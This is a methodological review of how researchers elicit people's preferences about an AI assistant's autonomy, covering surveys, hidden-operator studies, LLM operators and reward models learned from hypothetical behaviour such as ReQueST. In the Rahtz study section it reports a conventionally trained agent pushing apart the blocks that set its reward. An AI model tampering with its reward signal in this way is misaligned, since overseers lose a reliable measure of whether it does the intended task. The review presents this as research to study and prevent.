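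Wants and beliefs also get mixed up in a second question from the same survey. The question was how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, but Shao and colleagues report that workers generally "prefer" more human involvement than experts consider necessary. A worker could think a lot of collaboration is needed and wish it weren't. The answers are better evidence of what workers expect from AI than of how involved they want to be.

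### Reacting to examples and writing instructions

Ratings of whole tasks give little information about how an AI should behave during a task. In *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) studied an agent that sells a used camera for its owner. They simulated more than 30 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers, picked out six kinds of failure, and showed a transcript of each to ten employees of a US technology company, who thought aloud as they read. In one transcript, the agent accepted slightly less than the owner's minimum price. In another, it agreed to a phone call, which its instructions had not mentioned.

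The participants disagreed about rules that a developer might have taken for granted. One said that selling below the minimum price was unacceptable, while another was satisfied with it because negotiation is flexible. Most wanted the agent to disclose that it was a bot, but two worried that buyers would then look for ways to exploit it. One participant would have liked the agent to check before agreeing to the phone call, but was glad not to have to take the call. Their comments covered what the agent needs to know, how far it may act alone, how it should negotiate, how it affects the seller's reputation, what is ethical, and when it should contact the owner.

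All the participants said it was hard to imagine such situations in advance, which is a good reason to show people invented examples instead of asking them for rules from scratch. However, all six transcripts showed failures, and Goyal and colleagues had recruited people with disappointing experiences of online marketplaces. Both choices probably made participants more cautious. A study that mixes successes and failures would show more fairly how much freedom people want to give an agent.

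People can also reveal their assumptions by writing instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals from their own institution, all experienced AI users, to describe a project lasting several months. Each wrote one brief for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes per brief and the order balanced across participants. The researchers described the AI as competent, running on the latest models, and able to search the internet, write documents and run code.

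The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human. Participants usually gave the human a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI templates, lists of sources and rules about when to stop and report. One participant, planning a home renovation, listed the city departments the AI should consult, but said a human who did not know to go to the planning department would not be worth hiring.

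Participants wrote the extra rules because they expected the AI to take instructions literally and rush ahead, so not all of the rules should be read as preferences. When participants described their ideal AI, they wanted one that would question unclear goals and push back on bad assumptions, which is nearly the opposite of following a checklist. Nobody tested the briefs, so the study cannot show whether the AI needed the extra rules. Distrust also does not explain the whole difference between the briefs, since participants kept the human one short to save a colleague's time and avoid seeming rude.

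The comparison is still useful for designing a study. If someone tells both a human secretary and an AI calendar assistant never to move a meeting with a supplier, the rule probably reflects what they want. If they give the rule only to the AI, the researcher should ask what they think would go wrong without it.

People can underestimate or overestimate what an AI can do. The participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues expected so little judgement from the AI that they left little unsaid. Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory prompting*, worry instead that people who see only a rough prototype, or none, will overestimate what AI can do. They propose having a researcher put the participant's requests to a real model and ask the participant whether each reply is useful, surprising or wrong. This means participants see what the AI can do, and the method had been piloted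 with only two people. But its first step, asking about a decision the person recently had to make, also works without a system.

### Wording the question

For the calendar assistant, an open question might read:

> Your diary shows the weekly project call and a talk with a supplier both at ten tomorrow, and you have not noticed. An assistant can change your diary and email the people in it. In clashes like this, it picks the right meeting to move 95 times out of 100. When it picks the wrong one, you spend about twenty minutes fixing the mistake. What should the assistant do, if anything, and what should it tell you? If your answer depends on something, what does it depend on, and what should the assistant do in each case?

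The question describes a specific situation so that people don't have to invent one, but a clash from the respondent's own diary could replace it. The words "You have not noticed" let respondents decide whether the assistant should mention the clash unprompted. The question is about what the assistant should do, not how much supervision it would need.

The figure of 95 is the break-even point from the earlier time calculation, so the answers should show what else people care about. Other respondents could be given 75 or 99. If the answers are the same across all three figures, respondents may care about something other than time, or they may have ignored the number. Asking them afterwards how often they imagined the assistant making a mistake helps distinguish these explanations. A second answer that begins after the assistant has moved the wrong meeting would also be useful, since people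 rarely write about mistakes unprompted.

The researcher leaves room for the answer "it depends" because many people's preferences are conditional. One participant in the camera study would let an agent sell a camera with some freedom, but would want to be involved in every conversation about selling a house. A five-point scale turns such an answer into a 3, which looks the same as indifference. But "it depends" is also an easy way to avoid thinking, so the researcher should ask for one case in which the assistant may act and one in which it must ask first. If several people name the same condition, such as whether the other person is a customer, the next round of situations should vary it.

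## Simulating the system with a hidden human operator

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person (the "wizard", or operator) does some or all of the assistant's work. Participants have to clear up after the assistant's mistakes, at least for the length of a session, whereas people answering a written question might only read that it moves the wrong meeting one time in twenty.

Researchers used this method before it had a name. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces it to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested their idea for a self-service airline ticket kiosk. In the early 1980s, Gould and colleagues studied a "listening typewriter" that appeared to type whatever people dictated, while a hidden typist did the typing. Kelley, who named the method in 1983, simulated a calendar that people could operate in ordinary English. He began by producing every response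 himself, then gradually handed the work to a program he built around the phrases people had typed.

Kelley wanted to know how people word their requests, and an unusually clever operator affects that fairly little. The operator's skill matters far more when the question is how much freedom to give an assistant, because participants see what the simulated system can do rather than what the real one can do. If someone spends an hour with a careful operator and then lets the calendar assistant move meetings unasked, they have expressed a preference about an assistant as good as that operator. The preference may not apply to the finished assistant if it is worse.

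### Scripting the operator

The researcher must therefore decide beforehand how good the operator will be. For the calendar assistant, the operator could have five buttons, one for each option, with prewritten messages. Staying silent needs a button too, because otherwise the log would look the same whether the operator chose to say nothing or was looking elsewhere. Software can store the list of clashes and show the operator which meeting to move, including when to move the wrong one. Otherwise, operators would choose when to make mistakes, and would probably make them where they do least harm.

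A free conversation needs more preparation. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues hired five customer-support workers to play a travel-booking chatbot (*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, 2020). The operators rehearsed with the researchers, used template replies for common exchanges and kept to a neutral tone. They answered only from a handmade database of flights and hotels, listed every match in database order, and said they did not have the information when the database did not cover a question. They did not know which description of the chatbot a participant had read, so they could not treat the groups differently.

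In the first experiment, 13 participants still suspected a human, mostly because of a typo or a slow reply, and the researchers excluded them. They identified these people by asking everyone how they thought the system worked technically, which doesn't hint that a human might be involved. Templates prevent most typos. The simplest way to hide differences in reply time is to send every message after the same delay, long enough for the operator's slowest routine decision. But participants will judge the delay as part of the assistant. People who wait fifteen seconds for each question may want fewer questions than they would from an assistant that responds in two.

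Operators also differ from one another and improve with practice. In *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2022) had three university librarians play a search assistant, each for nine of the 27 sessions. Their statistical analysis controlled for which librarian ran each session and how many she had already run. This adjusts for one librarian being quicker than another, but it cannot show how people would react to an assistant less capable than any librarian.

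The log should record the time and text of each message, what the participant was doing just before it, how they responded, and any departure from the script. A pilot with a few people will show whether the operator can keep up. Pilots are just as useful with real models. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for an in-car assistant that revealed long delays, which the team might otherwise have mistaken for design flaws.

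### Running the calendar at two success rates

To find out how far a preference depends on the operator, the researcher can vary only the operator's success rate. Each participant gets an invented diary, a page explaining which meetings matter and why, and 20 clashes. In a few practice clashes beforehand, the assistant asks which meeting to move, so that everyone knows what answering a question is like. After that, it moves a meeting every time and reports the change. It picks correctly in 15 of the 20 clashes for half the participants and in 19 for the other half. All the mistakes should be of one kind, because Kocielnik and colleagues found in their email study that people accepted false alarms more readily than missed requests.

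Participants have to lose time when the system makes a mistake. Twenty minutes per repair is too long for a laboratory study, but the researcher can keep the earlier ratio of twenty to one. If answering a question takes five seconds, repairing a wrong move (writing an apology and finding a new time) should take about 100. Answering 20 questions would then take 100 seconds, while repairs would take 500 seconds in the version with five mistakes and 100 seconds in the version with one. Participants who care only about time should prefer questions in the first version and be indifferent in the second.

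At the end, participants choose which of the five options they want for ten more clashes, and the assistant then behaves that way, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. If, for example, 30 percent choose "move and report" after seeing 15 correct moves and 60 percent choose it after seeing 19, the team should report both figures. Before relying on either, the team needs to measure how often the real assistant picks correctly in the same clashes. If the two percentages are similar, the team should ask participants how many moves were correct, to check that they noticed the mistakes.

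Testing whether the operator's skill matters takes more people than a typical guessability study. With 42 participants per version, the researcher has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 30 versus 60 percent. With 20 per version, the chance is about 50 percent, so a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that the operator's skill doesn't matter.

Matching an assistant's success rate does not fully match its skill, though. A human operator who makes mistakes on schedule still understands a reply like "not her, she's flying in specially", which a real assistant might not. Scripted mistakes also fall at random, while a real assistant might fail mostly on one kind of meeting, which users could learn to watch for. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that realistic machine-learning errors are hard to simulate and that how researchers simulate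 them affects how people judge the system. If the team has an early prototype, the operator can replay the prototype's actual mistakes.

### Whether to tell participants about the operator

Participants in a hidden-operator study agree to use what they believe is a program, but a stranger reads what they type. With a real diary, the stranger might see a medical appointment or a job interview, which is another reason to use an invented one. Khadpe and colleagues revealed the operator in a debriefing at the end of each session. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data then, because they agreed to take part without knowing who would see it.

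Avula and colleagues told participants from the start that a person was operating the system. Twenty-seven pairs of students used Slack, a workplace messaging service, to make joint decisions such as choosing a volunteering programme in Africa. They could not search the web themselves and had to ask "Max", whom they knew to be a librarian in another room. The researchers wanted everyone to have the same expectations of Max's intelligence, since such expectations affect how people judge a system. They also doubted that participants would believe a machine could offer unprompted advice on how to approach a task. The second reason is weaker now that people are used to capable chatbots.

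Each pair tried three versions of Max. One only returned search results, another could also ask clarifying questions, and the third could do both and make suggestions, including unprompted ones. On seven-point scales, participants rated the third version 0.92 points more disruptive than the first and enjoyed working with it 0.52 points less. But they considered more aspects of the decision with the third version than with either of the others. A developer who looked only at the ratings might remove the suggestions, even though they seem to have broadened the discussion.

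Telling participants about the operator makes some of their complaints hard to interpret. Two comments described Max as spying or intrusive, and one participant felt that the suggestions showed a lack of confidence in the pair's decision. People might mind a librarian listening in but not software doing the same, or they might mind software more. Temporary deception is therefore easier to justify in a study of how closely an assistant should monitor its user than in a study of, say, how much detail a search result should contain. As a compromise, researchers can tell participants that a person may be doing some of the work without saying which parts, though this probably makes participants look for the person.

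### What the introduction should say

Even a consistent operator can get different reactions depending on what participants have read about the system. Khadpe and colleagues tested this by telling people what their travel chatbot was "modeled after". In the first experiment, 140 people planned a trip after reading one of four metaphors or none. Two metaphors suggested high competence ("trained professional travel assistant" and "shrewd travel executive") and two suggested low competence ("toddler" and "inexperienced teenager"). The hidden operators followed the same instructions for everyone, and the groups' conversations did not differ significantly in word use.

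| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it, among other people who never used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in which 80 new people read a metaphor and rated the chatbot without using it. They preferred the chatbot when the metaphor made it sound competent, whereas people who had used it were keener on it after an unflattering metaphor. A researcher who relied on written descriptions would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who ran the simulation.

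Khadpe and colleagues explain the result as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. Usability ratings rose after use in both groups, so even the people who expected a professional were pleasantly surprised overall, though less so than the others. The effect may also depend largely on one unusual label, "toddler". In another experiment with five metaphors and about 20 people for each, intention to adopt was 4.42 for "toddler" but between 3.35 and 3.55 for "young student", "recent graduate" and "trained professional", which did not differ significantly from one another. All of these participants were talking to a competent human, and an assistant that behaved more like a toddler might not benefit from being described as one.

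For the calendar study, this means leaving out job titles such as "your new digital secretary," a metaphor that suggests considerable competence. People in the first experiment who read no metaphor expected almost as much (2.99) as those who read a competent one, so the introduction should also say what the assistant can do and where it may fail. The researcher should record participants' expectations before the session begins.

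Claims about how a system works can change how well people expect to do and how they rate their performance, even when there is no system. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people scrambled words to solve and told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, though nothing was adjusting it. In the first experiment, which recruited 369 people and analysed 255, one group read that the difficulty depended on their mistakes, another that it depended on their pulse and facial expressions, and a third that it did not adapt. People in the mistakes group expected to do better than the third group did, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The pulse-and-face description had no significant effect on either rating, and the share of words solved did not differ significantly between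 any of the groups.

In the second experiment, each person solved 40 words with the supposed pulse-and-face AI and 40 without it, in varying order. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 words with the AI and 21 without. They solved about 24 either way, but still rated the AI condition more favourably afterwards. Because each person did both conditions, the comparison was obvious, and some may have reported the difference they thought the researchers were looking for.

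The placebo experiments measured what people thought of their own performance, so they don't show directly that a sham AI changes how much freedom people would give an assistant. Still, they show that a study using a phrase like "learns your priorities" needs a control group. The researcher could include the phrase in the introduction for half the participants while the operator follows the same script for everyone. If the half who read it want the assistant to act more often, the phrase caused the difference.

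It is hard to predict whether an impressive description will raise or lower ratings. Such descriptions lowered them in the travel study and raised them in the word puzzles. This may be because a conversation gives people plenty of evidence about a chatbot's competence, while it is hard to tell whether a series of puzzles is adapting. But participants in the mistakes group could have checked whether an error led to an easier word, and the description still affected them.

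Park and colleagues recommend describing a system by its inputs, tasks and limits, and leaving out "AI-powered" and comparisons with commercial products. For the calendar, the introduction could read:

> This assistant can read the diary in front of you, move meetings and email the people in them. It sometimes moves the wrong meeting. You can reply to its messages in your own words.

Both groups in the test of two success rates should read this text. If it also gave the success rate, the researcher could not tell whether participants were reacting to the stated rate or to the mistakes.

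### From a simulated assistant to a working one

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) used a hidden operator to design an assistant that offers unprompted help with a data dashboard. Fourteen people explored public data on fatal police use of force while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. A researcher who had studied the dashboard beforehand watched and sent them messages, some of which were edited drafts from GPT-4o, a language model. The participants believed that an AI was following along. They took up the help 38 of the 70 times the researcher stepped in unasked.

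That share, 54 percent, is a poor measure of how often people want unprompted help in general, because it depends on one researcher's timing and knowledge. Khan and colleagues instead used the study for design ideas, taking the kinds of help the assistant would offer mainly from the 38 successes and using the other 32 cases and the interviews to work out when it should ask first or stay silent. They also tuned the working version to recognise moments when help had succeeded, so some of the researcher's judgement carried over into the software.

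They then had 16 people spend about an hour using the working assistant, inspecting its decisions and testing its settings, before choosing how much initiative it could take. Seven allowed it to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent unless they asked for help, and three said it depended on the situation. Khan and colleagues do not treat these choices as stable preferences. The two studies also do not show whether a simulation predicts what people want from a real system, because the first group did not choose from the same settings.

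A direct comparison would give one group the simulated calendar assistant and another the real one, with the same introduction, scheduling clashes and final question. The operator's script should match the real assistant's measured success rate and delay. If the groups still want different things, the likely causes are differences in the kinds of mistakes made and in how replies are handled. Using separate groups also prevents a first session from changing how people see a second, as can happen in before-and-after designs.

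### Language models as operators

A human operator gets tired and can serve only one or two people at a time. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) propose using a language model instead, and testing it on simulated participants first. They had GPT-4 play a chatbot that, in some conversations, tried to persuade people to buy an electric car, electrify their home or donate to charity. Another copy of GPT-4 played the participant, with an invented age, income and political affiliation. They generated 131 conversations of 25 messages each and checked them automatically for toxic language, tone, repetition and readability, among other things. Researchers can fix the problems they find this way before moving on to real people.

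The chatbot's messages were almost never toxic, and their tone did not depend on whom it was talking to. But they grew more repetitive as the conversations went on, and some conversations drifted off track. Two copies of one model may also get stuck in patterns that a human participant would interrupt. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these faults may be rarer in current models, but the order of testing still makes sense.

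A study of preferences needs different automatic checks, because a calendar operator can be polite and varied and still ruin the study by correcting a mistake it was supposed to make. The checks should measure how many of the five scripted mistakes the model made in the test conversations, and whether it took any action outside the permitted list or revealed the script. It is safer to let ordinary software decide which meeting to move and have the model only word the message and interpret replies.

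A model's wording still varies, even when two participants type the same thing. Park and colleagues recommend constraining the prompt where consistency matters, preparing replacement outputs in case the model fails, and recording every prompt, output and delay, with invented facts and long delays labelled in the log. Their advice is useful here, although it comes from four studies in which people knowingly or unknowingly used generative AI prototypes, without hidden operators. In one of their studies of in-car assistants, separating the sessions with invented facts from those without made it clearer which usability ratings reflected the design. In the calendar study, the researcher should check the success rate each participant actually saw, because an unscripted mistake would turn 19 correct moves into 18.

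A language model that can convincingly simulate the calendar assistant may be good enough to serve as the real one. If so, the team could test it directly, and a simulation would be useful mainly for showing people something the real system does not yet do. For example, the simulated assistant might make far fewer mistakes than today's assistants, or appear to cancel a contract when nothing has happened outside the laboratory.

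## Training a reward model on hypothetical behaviour

A hidden operator can take a participant through perhaps twenty scheduling clashes, but a working assistant will face thousands of them, many unlike anything in the study. A reward model is one way to extend people's judgements to new cases. It is usually a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a predicted reward, a number that should be higher the better people would find the behaviour. Developers then train an agent to earn high predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from people's comparisons in 2017, and Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling in 2018 as a research direction for getting agents to do what their users want.

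The people who supply the judgements, called labellers, often compare two trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a log in which the assistant spots the clash, emails the supplier and moves the talk to Thursday. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out the usual assumption about how people choose. Each step has some reward for the labeller, who adds up the rewards in each trajectory and tends to pick the one with the higher total. If the totals are *R*(A) and *R*(B), then:

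*P*(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

If two trajectories have equal total rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one leads by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it leads by 3, 95 percent. Training adjusts the network until its rewards make the labellers' choices as likely as possible. If 80 percent of labellers prefer a log in which the assistant asks over one in which it moves a meeting, the difference in reward is about 1.4. That difference would be the same whether everyone leaned slightly towards asking or a fifth of people strongly opposed it.

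### Why judge behaviour that no agent has carried out

Asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour avoids the harm of trying it out. This harm is a particular problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that must go over a cliff before the agent learns to avoid cliffs.

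Invented behaviour also lets a researcher ask about cases that are too rare to wait for. Suppose every outsider in a user's diary so far has been a customer. The user's judgements about that diary fit the rules "never move a meeting with an outsider" and "never move a meeting with a customer" equally well. The user's answer about an invented clash involving a supplier shows which rule they hold.

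### How ReQueST chooses its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts with a few demonstrations that the user has labelled, and then works as follows:

1. Learn a model of the environment. An agent takes random actions without the user present, and the algorithm learns which starting situations are likely and what tends to follow each action.
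2. Synthesise trajectories that would be useful to ask about.
3. Have the user label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train an ensemble of reward models, meaning several networks (four in the experiments) that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. The average of their predictions gives the reward, and their disagreement shows where the prediction is uncertain.
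5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. Deploy an agent that uses the environment model to predict where different actions would lead, follows the plan with the highest predicted reward, and replans as it goes.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the trajectory that maximises:

*J*(trajectory) + λ × log *p*(trajectory)

Here *p* is how likely the trajectory is according to the environment model, and *J* measures how useful a label would be. Each round uses four versions of *J* and produces one trajectory for each:

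- Uncertainty: the networks disagree most about this behaviour. For the calendar, this might be a clash with a lunch that is partly work and partly social.
- High predicted reward: the reward model rates this behaviour as excellent, perhaps wrongly. A model that has learned only that people like diaries without clashes might give top marks to an assistant that deletes every meeting.
- Low predicted reward: the reward model rates this behaviour as terrible. These queries add examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data may lack.
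- Novelty: the behaviour is as different as possible from anything the user has labelled.

The constant λ sets the balance between realistic and informative questions. At zero, the search can produce situations that would never occur or that the user cannot understand, such as a diary with forty meetings at three in the morning. At very high values, the user sees plausible weeks in which little of interest happens. The best setting varied by experiment. Strict realism worked best in a racing game, where strange images were hard to interpret, while a λ of zero worked best in a navigation task.

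The high-reward queries let the user catch a mistake before any agent acts on it. In the navigation task, the demonstrations showed neutral positions near the start and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. From these, the reward model wrongly predicted that positions beyond the goal, even further up and to the right, would also be good. Its first high-reward queries were in that far corner, and after the user labelled them neutral, later ones moved to the goal.

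### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. In the first, a program had to recognise handwritten digits, with only fives to nines available in the training setting and only zeros to fours in the test. In the second, an agent had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap, and it started much closer to the trap in the test than in training. The third was a car-racing video game with the same conditions in training and test. The baselines were limited to feedback on examples from the training setting. In the navigation and racing tasks, these examples came from an agent that either followed the current reward model or acted at random.

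ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. In the navigation task, its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered one. The baselines learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

The navigation result depends heavily on how the task was set up. The baseline agents started far from the trap and rarely reached it, so they had almost no chance to query it. ReQueST could query any point on the map because it used a hand-coded model of movement, set λ to zero and queried single steps. When Reddy and colleagues tested the methods under the training conditions on the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Its advantage in these tasks came from being able to query situations that would appear only after deployment.

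In a separate comparison, choosing the questions carefully also helped. The baseline could draw random examples from the environment model, so it was no longer restricted to the training setting. ReQueST still needed fewer labels in the digit and navigation tasks and did clearly better in the racing game. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt most in the racing game, because examples of driving off the road were rare unless the algorithm searched for them.

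These experiments simulated every user with a program that took its labels from a known answer. The results therefore show that ReQueST can learn efficiently from accurate labels, but not that people judge hypothetical behaviour as they would judge real conduct. The program labels the trap as unsafe whether or not an agent has fallen into it. A person might not mind an invented log in which the assistant misses an appointment with a supplier, but be furious when it happens with their own supplier.

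The researcher also has to give each of the three labels a number. In the navigation task, a good step was worth 1 and an unsafe step −10, while in the racing game they were worth 10 and −1. Neutral steps were worth 0 in both. Suppose a calendar user labels a correct move good, a wrong move unsafe and a question neutral. With the navigation numbers, the assistant should act without asking if it picks the right meeting more than 91 percent of the time. With the same labels but the racing numbers, it should act if it is right more than 9 percent of the time. To learn how much worse a wrong move is than a question, the researcher could ask users to compare a log of ten questions and no mistakes with a log of one mistake and no questions.

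### Human raters in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent moved through a 3D arena and had to "eat" three apples by getting close to them. In one version, it could fall off the edge. The other version contained two red blocks. The distance between them set the reward that a conventionally trained agent received during training, so bumping into a block could corrupt what that agent learned.

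Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and their recordings trained the environment model. Judging behaviour took far less time. One contractor spent eight hours rating 500 short videos that the environment model had generated from random actions. It took another two hours to rate 200 more videos, chosen because the reward model predicted very high or very low rewards for them. For each video, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

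In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate one. A conventional reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe behaviour by a factor of 3 to 20, and every fall during its training was a contractor's mistake while exploring. In the version with the blocks, the conventional agent pushed them apart to raise its reward and barely did the task, while the ReQueST agent could still do the task.

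When Rahtz and colleagues used three labels like those in the original study instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 videos showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few good examples to learn from.

These results show that people can read synthetic videos well enough to train an agent. They show little about people's own preferences, because the contractors were given scoring rules. On a scale from −10 to 10, they had to draw 0 when no apple was visible, 2.5 for a distant apple, 10 for a very close one and −10 when the agent was too near the edge or a block. They also had to draw 0 when a video was too blurry to understand, so the reward model received the same score for an unreadable video as for one with no visible apple.

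Rahtz and colleagues chose settings for the reward model by checking how well agents performed in the actual arena, which a team with a dangerous system would not be able to do. The method also works less well when there is no visible warning before harm. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are few near misses to judge. Similarly, an assistant can send a confidential diary entry to the wrong person with little warning.

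More recent work develops parts of this approach. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes ReQueST as the closest earlier method and, like it, learns a reward model from human feedback in a learned simulation. As the title indicates, people also give justifications, which could help distinguish someone who objects to a moved meeting from someone who objects to not being told. *PRIMT* (2025) uses large pretrained models to generate trajectories and give feedback. One of its techniques changes a few steps of a trajectory and leaves the rest almost unchanged, so that a change in preference can be traced to those steps. Researchers could do the same with human labellers, for example by showing them two logs that differ only in whether the assistant reports moving the meeting.

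For a calendar assistant, the environment model would have to predict how people reply to emails, which probably means using a language model. If its simulated suppliers always answer "no problem", labellers will approve moves that real suppliers would resent. The team should compare simulated replies with real ones before collecting labels.

### How information, training and wording change comparisons

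Even when labellers understand what they see, the formula used to infer rewards from their choices may give the wrong result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this with a driving game on a grid. Each move normally subtracted one point, a coin added one, reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew the true reward. The participants then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

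People can compare such routes by the points collected so far, as the usual formula assumes. They can also judge the quality of the decisions by how far each route falls short of the best score the driver could have achieved. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may have more points even though its driver made worse decisions. In the calendar example, a log that ends just after the assistant moves the project call looks more productive than one that ends with an unanswered question, although asking may have been the better decision.

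Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one rule or the other without changing what anything in the game was worth. The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted people's choices, first in a control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| What changed | People per group | Points so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant score appeared beside each route | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
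| People trained to apply the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| People trained in one game, then tested in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Only the question changed | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants extra information had a large effect, even though nobody told them to use it. This isn't practical, however, because the displayed scores came from the true reward, which a real study is trying to discover. Changing the question is much easier. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards the path with more points, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made little difference, perhaps because people already judged paths that way.

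The researchers then trained reward models on these choices, using a formula that matched the rule they had encouraged, and checked how often the learned reward led to nearly optimal driving. The steered groups' choices generally produced better rewards than the control group's, even in the two cases where steering people towards decision quality had not made them follow that rule more closely. The exception was the group trained to count points and tested in the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of comparisons in which one route ended early, since even a consistent dataset can lack the cases needed to learn the reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

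Most of these groups were small, and the experiment on wording excluded 33 of 60 people for poor comprehension or inattention. The significance tests also treated every comparison as a separate observation, although each person made about 50, so the reported *p*-values overstate the certainty of the results. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to focus people on the expected outcome, but it significantly shifted their choices towards decision quality.

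Consistent answers do not show that labellers agree with the rule they are following. In the experiment with two games, people trained to count points reported less agreement with their rule than people trained to judge decisions (4.8 versus 6.6 on a seven-point scale). Yet the choices of those who counted points matched their rule more often, probably because adding up points is easier than judging decisions. The researchers also gave participants in these experiments the values to apply. With a real assistant, people may partly construct their preferences while answering, so a new question could change both their preferences and how they express them.

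### Choosing what a labeller sees

Before writing the question, the researcher should decide whether labellers will judge outcomes or decisions. Suppose an assistant that picks the right meeting 99 times in 100 picks the wrong one. A labeller will mark the choice down if asked "Which result would you rather have?" but may approve of it if asked "Which decision was better, given what the assistant knew?" If a dataset mixes the two kinds of judgment without labelling them, the reward model will learn a blend that represents neither.

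There is a good case for asking labellers about outcomes when the agent plans ahead, as ReQueST's does. The environment model estimates how likely each outcome is, so labellers don't have to guess how reliable the assistant is. They only need to judge how much worse a wrong move is than asking a question. The agent can then work out when to ask, and the team can update the success rate without asking people again. If labellers judge decisions instead, their guesses about reliability become part of the reward, and the agent counts the risk of a mistake again when it plans.

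Training a reward model on hypothetical behaviour works only if the outcomes cover everything people care about, including whether the assistant had permission to act. Each log of the assistant's actions should continue until the consequences are visible, such as a supplier's reply and the time spent rebooking. Some logs should cover several weeks, because a second mistake may damage trust more than the first, and a model that adds up separate rewards for each step can fail to capture this.

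Labellers also need a "can't tell" option that is separate from "neutral", so that confusing material is not counted as acceptable behaviour. To find out how much the wording of the question matters, the team can randomly give half the labellers a different question about the same logs and train a reward model on each half's labels. The two models would differ somewhat even if both halves had answered the same question. If they differ by more than that in how they would have the assistant handle the same clashes, the wording is influencing what the assistant does.

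## Checking stated preferences against people's choices

Researchers can also use the written scheduling clashes that train a reward model to test a rule the user has stated. Suppose a user tells the calendar assistant, "Always ask me before moving a meeting with someone outside the company." A researcher can work out what the rule requires in clashes the user hasn't seen, then ask the user what the assistant should do in each. If an answer conflicts with the rule and the user has learned nothing new about the assistant in between, the mismatch is an articulation error, meaning the rule didn't accurately express what the user wanted.

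The raw mismatch between a stated rule and people's choices overstates the rule's error, because people sometimes choose inconsistently and whoever applies the rule may misread it. The researcher therefore needs to compare the rule's predictions with other predictions of the same choices.

### Measuring articulation error

For the calendar assistant, the study could run as follows:

1. Write 40 varied clashes, state the same success rate for the assistant in all of them, and split them at random into two sets of 20.
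2. Ask each person what the assistant should do in the first set.
3. Ask them to write a rule for the assistant.
4. Ask them about the second set without saying that their answers will test the rule, since some people would follow the rule just to be consistent. Repeat a few clashes, well apart.
5. Predict each answer in the second set from the rule, from the person's choices in the first set, and from the most common answer among other participants.

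Half the participants should write their rule before making any choices, because 20 choices may teach people what they care about.

The match rate is the share of answers that a prediction gets right. Suppose it is 60 percent when predicting from other people's answers, 70 percent from the rule and 80 percent from the person's earlier choices. The rule is then informative, but less so than the choices. The ten-point gap between the rule and the choices is a better estimate of what the person failed to put into words than the 30 percent of answers that the rule got wrong. If the rule's match rate were below 60 percent, the team would do better to give everyone the popular default.

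The repeated clashes show how high a match rate could go. Suppose each clash has two options and a person departs from their usual preference at random one time in ten. They will give the same answer to a repeated clash 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and even a perfect rule will match only 90 percent of their answers. One person's match rate is also imprecise. With 20 clashes, a rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the results mostly describe groups.

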